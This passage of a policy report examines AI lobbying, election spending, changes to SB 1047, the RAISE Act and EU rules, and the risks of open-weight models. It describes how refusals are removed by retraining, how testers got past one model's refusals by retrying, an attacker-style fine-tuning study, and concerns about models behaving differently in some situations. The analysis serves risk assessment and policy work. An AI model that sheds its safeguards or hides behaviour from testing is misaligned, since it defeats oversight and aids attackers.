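Together, these six companies paid 324 lobbyists. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the following quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

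Readers can learn little from total lobbying spending about how companies lobbied on safety rules, because the totals also cover work on chips, taxes and child protection, and a company doesn't have to disclose which side it took. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying, for example, covered export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

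Companies also send legislators proposed wording, sometimes before the public can read the bill. Stan notes that a lobbyist involved in the talks was one of Reuters' sources when it described the unpublished Senate draft in September 2026.

Companies also influence the rules, more slowly, by funding research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, including work on testing. Such grants pay for useful studies, but they also mean that some experts who advise governments on tests have taken money from companies whose models would be tested.

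People move between government and AI companies in both directions. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic has hired Democrats, and a White House adviser accused it of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Some executives hold formal government roles while still running their companies. Issue One lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen among the members of a White House advisory council on AI.

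### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated AI spending in the 2026 congressional races. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The other, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

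More than a quarter of that money went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

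The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money crypto and AI committees spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

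*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, so voters probably weren't choosing between the two networks' policies. But a committee can influence legislators without winning many races, because those considering a strict bill may remember the $8 million spent against its co-author.

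The donors are partly hidden. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks federal disclosure rules. On the other side, Earle puts Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action at $40 million. Sledge describes the group as a nonprofit linked to the super PACs and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect because a group can use restricted money for its other work and save unrestricted gifts for campaigns.

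### SB 1047: a letter and its amendments

The clearest link between a company's request and a change in a bill comes from California in 2024. On 23 July, Anthropic wrote that it would support Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency. Wiener amended the bill in August and publicly credited Anthropic with several of the changes.

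| Subject | Before the August amendments | As passed | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division, but a board with a narrower role | It asked for this |
| Penalties before any harm | Available for unsafe practices | Only if there was an imminent threat to public safety | It asked for a similar limit |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" | Close to its proposal |
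| False statements | Perjury | Civil penalties | Many critics had objected |

The amendments are consistent with the first charge, since they removed duties and penalties from the developers the bill covered. But Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted, and it had a serious argument that officials knew too little to prescribe precautions. After the changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI.

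Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed, but his reasons only partly matched theirs. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, while Newsom wrote that California might well need its own rules. He may have found the companies' other arguments persuasive or worried about driving them out of the state, but his veto message doesn't show that lobbying decided the outcome.

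### New York's rewrite

The RAISE Act changed more than SB 1047 did, and most of the changes came after the legislature had passed it.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not mentioned |
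| Dangerous releases | Forbidden if they created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Reportable incidents | Included a model acting on its own, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly require injury, death or a catastrophe |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervising office | None | DIGIT |

The narrower definition of an incident came months before the break-ins of summer 2026. Under the 2025 wording, a developer might have had to report break-ins like these even if nobody was hurt.

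Companies got much of what they wanted when Governor Kathy Hochul replaced New York's text with one close to California's. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed separate state rules because they would create a patchwork, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the first version.

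The evidence that lobbying shaped the rewrite of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than for California's SB 1047, where a published letter matches the amendments. Governor Hochul said she changed the bill because the original duties were too vague, and President Trump had just threatened to penalise states whose AI laws he considered onerous. The rewrite also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added DIGIT, which large developers must pay for. The industry would probably not have asked for these provisions if it had controlled the text.

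A later veto is also hard to attribute to lobbying. In November 2026, Hochul rejected a bill that would have made chatbots warn users about inaccurate answers, saying it might violate free-speech protections. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had made the same objection. But American courts limit the government's power to compel speech, so her own lawyers could have reached that conclusion independently.

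New York may restore some of the duties it dropped. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### The European rules

In Europe, companies had to persuade the Commission, national governments and the European Parliament, and later the experts who drafted the Code of Practice.

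| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess and reduce risks | Parliament's 2023 text: all foundation models | AI Act: only models with systemic risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | First drafts of the Code: a risk that every signatory must assess | Not one of the four risks that signatories must always assess |
| Testing by outsiders | Drafts of the Code: required, with exceptions | Still required, with exceptions |

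In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. The French developer Mistral had argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister, which gave the company unusual access to the government. However, governments and companies both wanted European developers to catch up with American ones, so France might have taken the same position without being lobbied.

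Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied on an earlier version of the EU's AI Act, telling EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. Parliament's text did not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so the change can't be traced to OpenAI alone.

While the Code was being drafted, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the drafters while other participants had much less access. Developers got only some of what they wanted. The drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies should consider, but they kept outside testing, which Google had criticised. Meta did not get a text it was willing to sign.

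In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main remaining duties. A year later the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. The companies got part of what they asked for, but lobbying may not be the only cause of the delay, because the EU was also late in producing the technical standards that makers of high-risk systems needed.

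### From 90 days to 30

In an article for a Chinese military newspaper, *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, Wang (2026) reports that people in the industry pressed Trump to cut the 90-day review in early drafts of the June 2026 executive order to 14 days, and that the White House chose 30 days as a compromise. American reports of executives' objections support the general account, but not the 14-day figure. If the account is right, the industry won 60 of the 76 days it wanted cut.

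### A divided industry

The companies disagree more than the case studies show. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a model's release, while OpenAI wants mandatory federal testing without that power. OpenAI's position is less clear because its president funds a network that favours light regulation. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have more consistently opposed binding rules for models.

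Microsoft moved towards supporting stricter rules in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that government testing of the most advanced models before release be "mandatory under the rule of law". It also calls for legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves without meaningful human oversight, and for legislation that would let officials restrict a developer's access to computing power if other measures failed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the industry had created a system that no one in it "controls or feels fully accountable to address" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*).

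These proposals would place some burden on Microsoft, which, as a cloud provider, would have to check who rents large amounts of computing power. But the strictest testing would apply to "frontier-defining models", most of which come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The paper also recommends that governments build on the industry's existing standards and involve its experts from the start. That would save time, and it would let companies influence the details of a law after Congress had passed it.

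A company's response to a specific bill is one way to judge such support. Microsoft published its paper a day after California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27. The paper will deserve more weight if Microsoft backs those bills, or proposes amendments that keep their main duties, than if it says only that Congress should act instead.

### Safety groups and their funders

Safety groups also write bills and lobby for them. In California an outside "sponsor" often proposes a bill, helps draft it and organises support. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project now sponsor AB 1 and SB 27, Newsweek reports.

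On 16 September 2026, during the Senate talks, 20 organisations sent senators a joint letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as groups devoted to AI safety. They made three demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine models before internal use as well as before release.
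- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The third demand conflicted with the senators' plan to override state laws. Because the talks stalled without a published text, nobody can tell whether the letter changed anything.

AI safety groups have wealthy backers too. The largest funder of AI safety work has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a way for one donor's view of AI risk to enter government. Defenders replied that Congress badly needed people who understood AI.

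Companies have also questioned who funds the groups. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for documents about its funding and its work on SB 53. Encode said that Musk had not funded it and called the subpoena intimidation.

In the 2026 elections, groups on both sides of AI regulation spent money, and Public First spent almost twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But much of the pro-regulation money comes from Anthropic, so groups that accept it may find it harder to criticise a company that many of them want the state to restrain.

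### What might limit capture

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen pointed to companies' power to set the agenda, 13 to advocacy and 10 to influence over academic research. Seventeen interviews can show what informed people fear but not how often capture happens.

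Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, stricter ethics and disclosure rules, and better access for civil society. Expertise may matter most, because an official who can't judge a company's claim that a test is unworkable has to accept it or ignore it.

Campaign Legal Center, which focuses on elections, wants fuller disclosure of donors, better enforcement of the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending. Ending unlimited spending would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, so it won't affect the next round of AI bills.

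Legislators could also disclose who helped write their bills. The European Parliament already requires members who lead work on a law to list the outside organisations that gave them input. Outsiders can trace the changes in SB 1047 because Anthropic's letter set out its proposals, and a list of names would not have been enough. Publishing the wording that companies and campaigners submit would let outsiders do the same for other bills.

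## How open-weight models would be treated

Most of the duties that companies and campaigners argue over depend on the developer still controlling its model after release. Once a developer publishes the weights, an order to it no longer affects most people who run the model.

### What a regulator loses when weights are public

Model weights cannot be withdrawn from circulation once they are published. If EU officials recalled an open-weight model, or California suspended one under AB 1, the developer would take down its own copy, but other people would go on sharing theirs. Officials who wrongly clear a closed model can still correct the mistake for future users, which is impossible once weights are published.

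Safeguards are also easy to remove. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and can leave out the filters and monitoring, which usually run as separate software on the developer's servers. Sometimes even retraining is unnecessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the British testers got past this by repeating the attempt a few times.

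Nobody can monitor what people do with copies of an open-weight model on their own machines, which weakens incident reporting. Under the state laws, the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, and the developer of an open-weight model may first hear of one from news reports.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. If one company builds a model, another retrains it and a criminal misuses the result, all three have contributed to the harm. The laws differ most in how they treat the company that retrained the model.

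### How the laws and bills deal with publication

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a free and open-source general-purpose model need not prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies for this exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, which rules out research-only licences.

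The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and its developer then has the same obligations as the developer of a closed model. The duty to protect the weights against theft makes little sense once they are published, but it still matters during development.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "derivative" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A retrained copy would have counted as a derivative unless someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to retrain it. Such a copy would have been a new model, and whoever retrained it would have taken over the developer's duties. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so publishing weights would not have automatically violated it.

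The bill's "reasonable care" standard would not have made a developer liable for every misuse of its weights. But removing refusals is so cheap and common that a careful developer would have had to expect it, so the bill might well have stopped some weights from being published. Opponents went further, arguing that no company would publish weights if it were held responsible for what strangers did with them.

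SB 53, which California enacted, neither exempts open-weight models nor imposes special duties on their developers. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, so a developer that releases weights must publish the usual transparency report. The law's list of reportable incidents, which New York shares, is poorly suited to open models. One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises anyone to download them.

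S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill before the U.S. Congress, counts "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system" as deployment, so a developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme before publishing the weights. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, but does not define that phrase.

Among the federal bills of 2026, the MONITOR Act is the best suited to open-weight models because it would require officials' approval before release. The blocking powers in the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline would help with these models only if officials used them before the weights were published.

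Gladstone AI made the most restrictive proposal in 2024, when it suggested that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. A few months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan went further and encouraged American developers to publish weights.

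### One model in three pairs of hands

Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, publishes its weights in September. A small security firm uses another 10^24 operations to make Alder better at exploiting software flaws. The firm also removes Alder's refusals and publishes the result as Rowan. In November, a thief runs Rowan on a rented server and steals a hospital's patient records.

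The thief has broken ordinary hacking laws, so prosecutors don't need an AI statute. The frontier laws matter for the other two.

| Law or bill | Alder's developer | Rowan's maker |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Owes all the duties for systemic-risk models | Probably owes none of them |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Owes reasonable care over Alder and Rowan | Owes none of the developer's duties |
| California and New York | Owes a safety framework and a report on Alder | Falls outside the law |
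| S. 2938 | Must take part in testing before it publishes Alder | Must take part too, if the change is "substantial" |

The company that made Rowan gave the thief the most help, but only S. 2938 might cover that company. The other rules measure a company's contribution by the computing power it used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters a model generally counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and Rowan's maker used 0.5%. If it had used 7 × 10^25 operations, it would have exceeded both that limit and SB 1047's, but the California and New York laws would still not have covered it because it would not itself have used 10^26.

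Computing power is a poor measure of how much a firm has changed a model, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little of it. S. 2938 avoids this problem but creates others. A hospital that retrained Alder to summarise its own records might count as a developer and have to join the programme, even if it never shared the result. Rowan's maker could give officials Rowan's weights but not Alder's original training data, which it never had. The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would also quickly bankrupt a small firm.

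Legislators could instead place a duty on anyone who publishes a version of a frontier model with its safeguards removed or a listed dangerous ability increased. That duty would apply to Rowan but not to the hospital. It wouldn't stop anonymous uploads, but it would give sites that distribute models a clear reason to take such versions down.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

An ordinary safeguard test shows how a model behaves as released. For an open-weight model, testers also need to know how it behaves after someone retrains it to cause harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same point and describes such tests on the larger of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025.

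*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated these risks for an open-weight model. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't have built it. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

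They then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

- In biology, the retrained model improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, where it led by a point.
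- On average across outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.
- In hacking, retraining made little difference. Neither the retrained model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which it considers a model highly dangerous, so these results supported publication. The study is good evidence about a capable attacker because OpenAI used its own best training methods, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The training sets were also fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They didn't retrain rival open models similarly, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with those models.

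The reassuring result about hacking is also out of date. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An expert would need about 20 hours to do the same, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulation had no defenders, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems once it is inside.

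OpenAI also weighed how much its model would add to what attackers could already download. This is sensible to measure because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each adds little. A law would therefore need a fixed limit as well.

Developers could leave time for safety tests by offering a model through their own servers before publishing its weights. Moonshot began offering K3 this way on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American testers reported in their first results that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had no power to delay publication. Under an approval law, officials could use that interval to decide whether to allow publication. They would need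 the weights, though, because testers who work through a company's servers usually can't retrain a model as an attacker would.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before publication

If attackers can undo refusals, a developer might do better to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with K3's successor. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the scores were:

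| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than K3. An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. The figures don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill by retraining K3.1 Pro on the removed material, which matters more for an open model than the score on release day.

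In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the training data for models of about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt, so an attacker could partly make up for the missing knowledge with a search tool.

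OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous biology from its open model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared this model with a similar closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and the two scored about the same on biology. This may be because halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the dangerous material. Their models were also much smaller, and a larger model might work out some of what its developer left out.

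Filtering training data will probably help less against hacking than against biological weapons. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from specific documents that a developer can find and remove, but much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. K3.1 Pro nearly matched a leading closed model on a coding test, which fits this explanation.

*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, covers two safeguards: making weights resistant to tampering and erasing risky knowledge after training. Critics have found that these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker. A regulator should therefore test any such safeguard by attacking it rather than rely on the developer's description of how it works.

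### The case for publishing weights

Published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers don't need permission to study the model's internals, repeat one another's experiments or try to break its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists open research and testing among the advantages of open-weight models, and AISI relies on such models for some of its safety work.

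Open models are also cheap. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both always solved, and estimates an average cost per task of $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Legitimate businesses benefit from the same low prices. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and has paid Alibaba nothing for them.

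A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model depends less on its supplier. The supplier can't raise the price, withdraw the version the company uses or read its data. When export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, its customers could do nothing, while a company with its own copy of a model could have kept using it.

These benefits are strongest for models well behind the frontier, which lack most of the dangerous abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, recommending "responsible openness" combined with investment in technical safeguards and in society's readiness for misuse.

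### What attackers have done with open models

The time between a closed model's release and an open equivalent is shrinking. AISI found that through most of 2025, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking skill. For two open models it tested in 2026, the gap was 4 to 7 months. If the gap stayed that size, attackers could download an open model matching a closed one released in April 2026 sometime between August and November. AISI cautions that open developers may take longer to match an unusually large advance like Mythos, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models in July.

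A shorter gap leaves defenders less time to repair flaws with the closed model before attackers have anything as good.

Attackers are already using open models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed their lower cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Resellers provide access to models that run on someone else's computers, so restricting open weights would not have removed every source of AI for attackers.

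The agency didn't estimate how many attacks relied on open models, and it found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses. Its report is good evidence that open models make ordinary crime easier, but it doesn't show that they have caused harm on the scale that frontier laws aim to prevent.

### Can one country control publication?

House Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published an investigation of Chinese open models in American companies on 20 November 2026. The investigation, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, found that these models are widely used but that much of the use is hard to track. IANS reports that DoorDash alone had approved and deployed 25 families of them that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

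The chairmen compare the use of Chinese models with the spread of telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would also take years. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash expected to need about six months to replace one model built into a larger system, and the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The chairmen's argument about hidden behaviour is stronger, because ordinary tests may not reveal that a model acts differently in some situations.

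The committees say Chinese models have spread partly because no American alternative is as good for the price, which complicates the case for restricting American open models. If American developers had to wait for permission to publish and Chinese developers did not, more companies would use Chinese weights, which criminals could also download. S. 2938 would do little to stop Chinese developers from publishing, since officials could rarely collect its fines from them.

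A national rule could still delay the spread of advanced abilities. The strongest American models are closed, and preventing the release of their weights preserves the months when only their developers' customers have those abilities. The House investigation also concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, stopping developers from copying American models' answers would also delay foreign open models.

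Officials could also regulate the businesses that use a model. McKernon and colleagues propose customer checks for their register that would require Airbnb to stop using an unregistered Chinese model, even if the model's developer ignored American law. The House chairmen also recommend finding out which models are running in American systems. Such checks would work for honest companies but would not stop a thief from using an unregistered model.

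The best open models are large enough that criminals would have some difficulty running them. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, its weights fill about 1.5 terabytes, which takes at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such a machine, but anyone can rent one by the hour, so requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities might catch some attackers. It would catch fewer as smaller models, which need less hardware, became more capable.

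A government that can't keep dangerous models out has more reason to test foreign weights as soon as they appear, as the British and American institutes did with K3. The tests can't stop the release, but hospitals and software companies can learn from the results how soon they need to be ready.

### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

Some researchers conclude that governments should put less effort into controlling models and more into withstanding their misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a defence that depends on aligning every model, or on keeping the strongest ones in a few hands, would eventually fail. They want a range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

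Resilience means society can absorb an attack, whichever model the attacker used. Software companies can repair flaws faster, hospitals can keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. The British agency's findings support the argument for resilience against cyberattacks. If attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, organisations that fix those weaknesses are protected whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model.

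The argument for resilience is weaker for harms that spread faster than people can respond. A company can install a software patch within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and screening DNA orders helps only if nearly every supplier does it. Resilience also costs money that the companies creating the risk don't have to pay. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Washington think tank IFP, warns that private incentives to prevent misuse could be far too small for the risks that new AI technologies impose on the public.

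Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that resilience makes other defences unnecessary. Testing a model before publication can help defenders anticipate threats, and delaying publication gives them time to prepare. But this time helps only if they use it. A small hospital that leaves its software unpatched for a year gains nothing when officials hold back a model for 45 days or when open developers need seven months to catch up.
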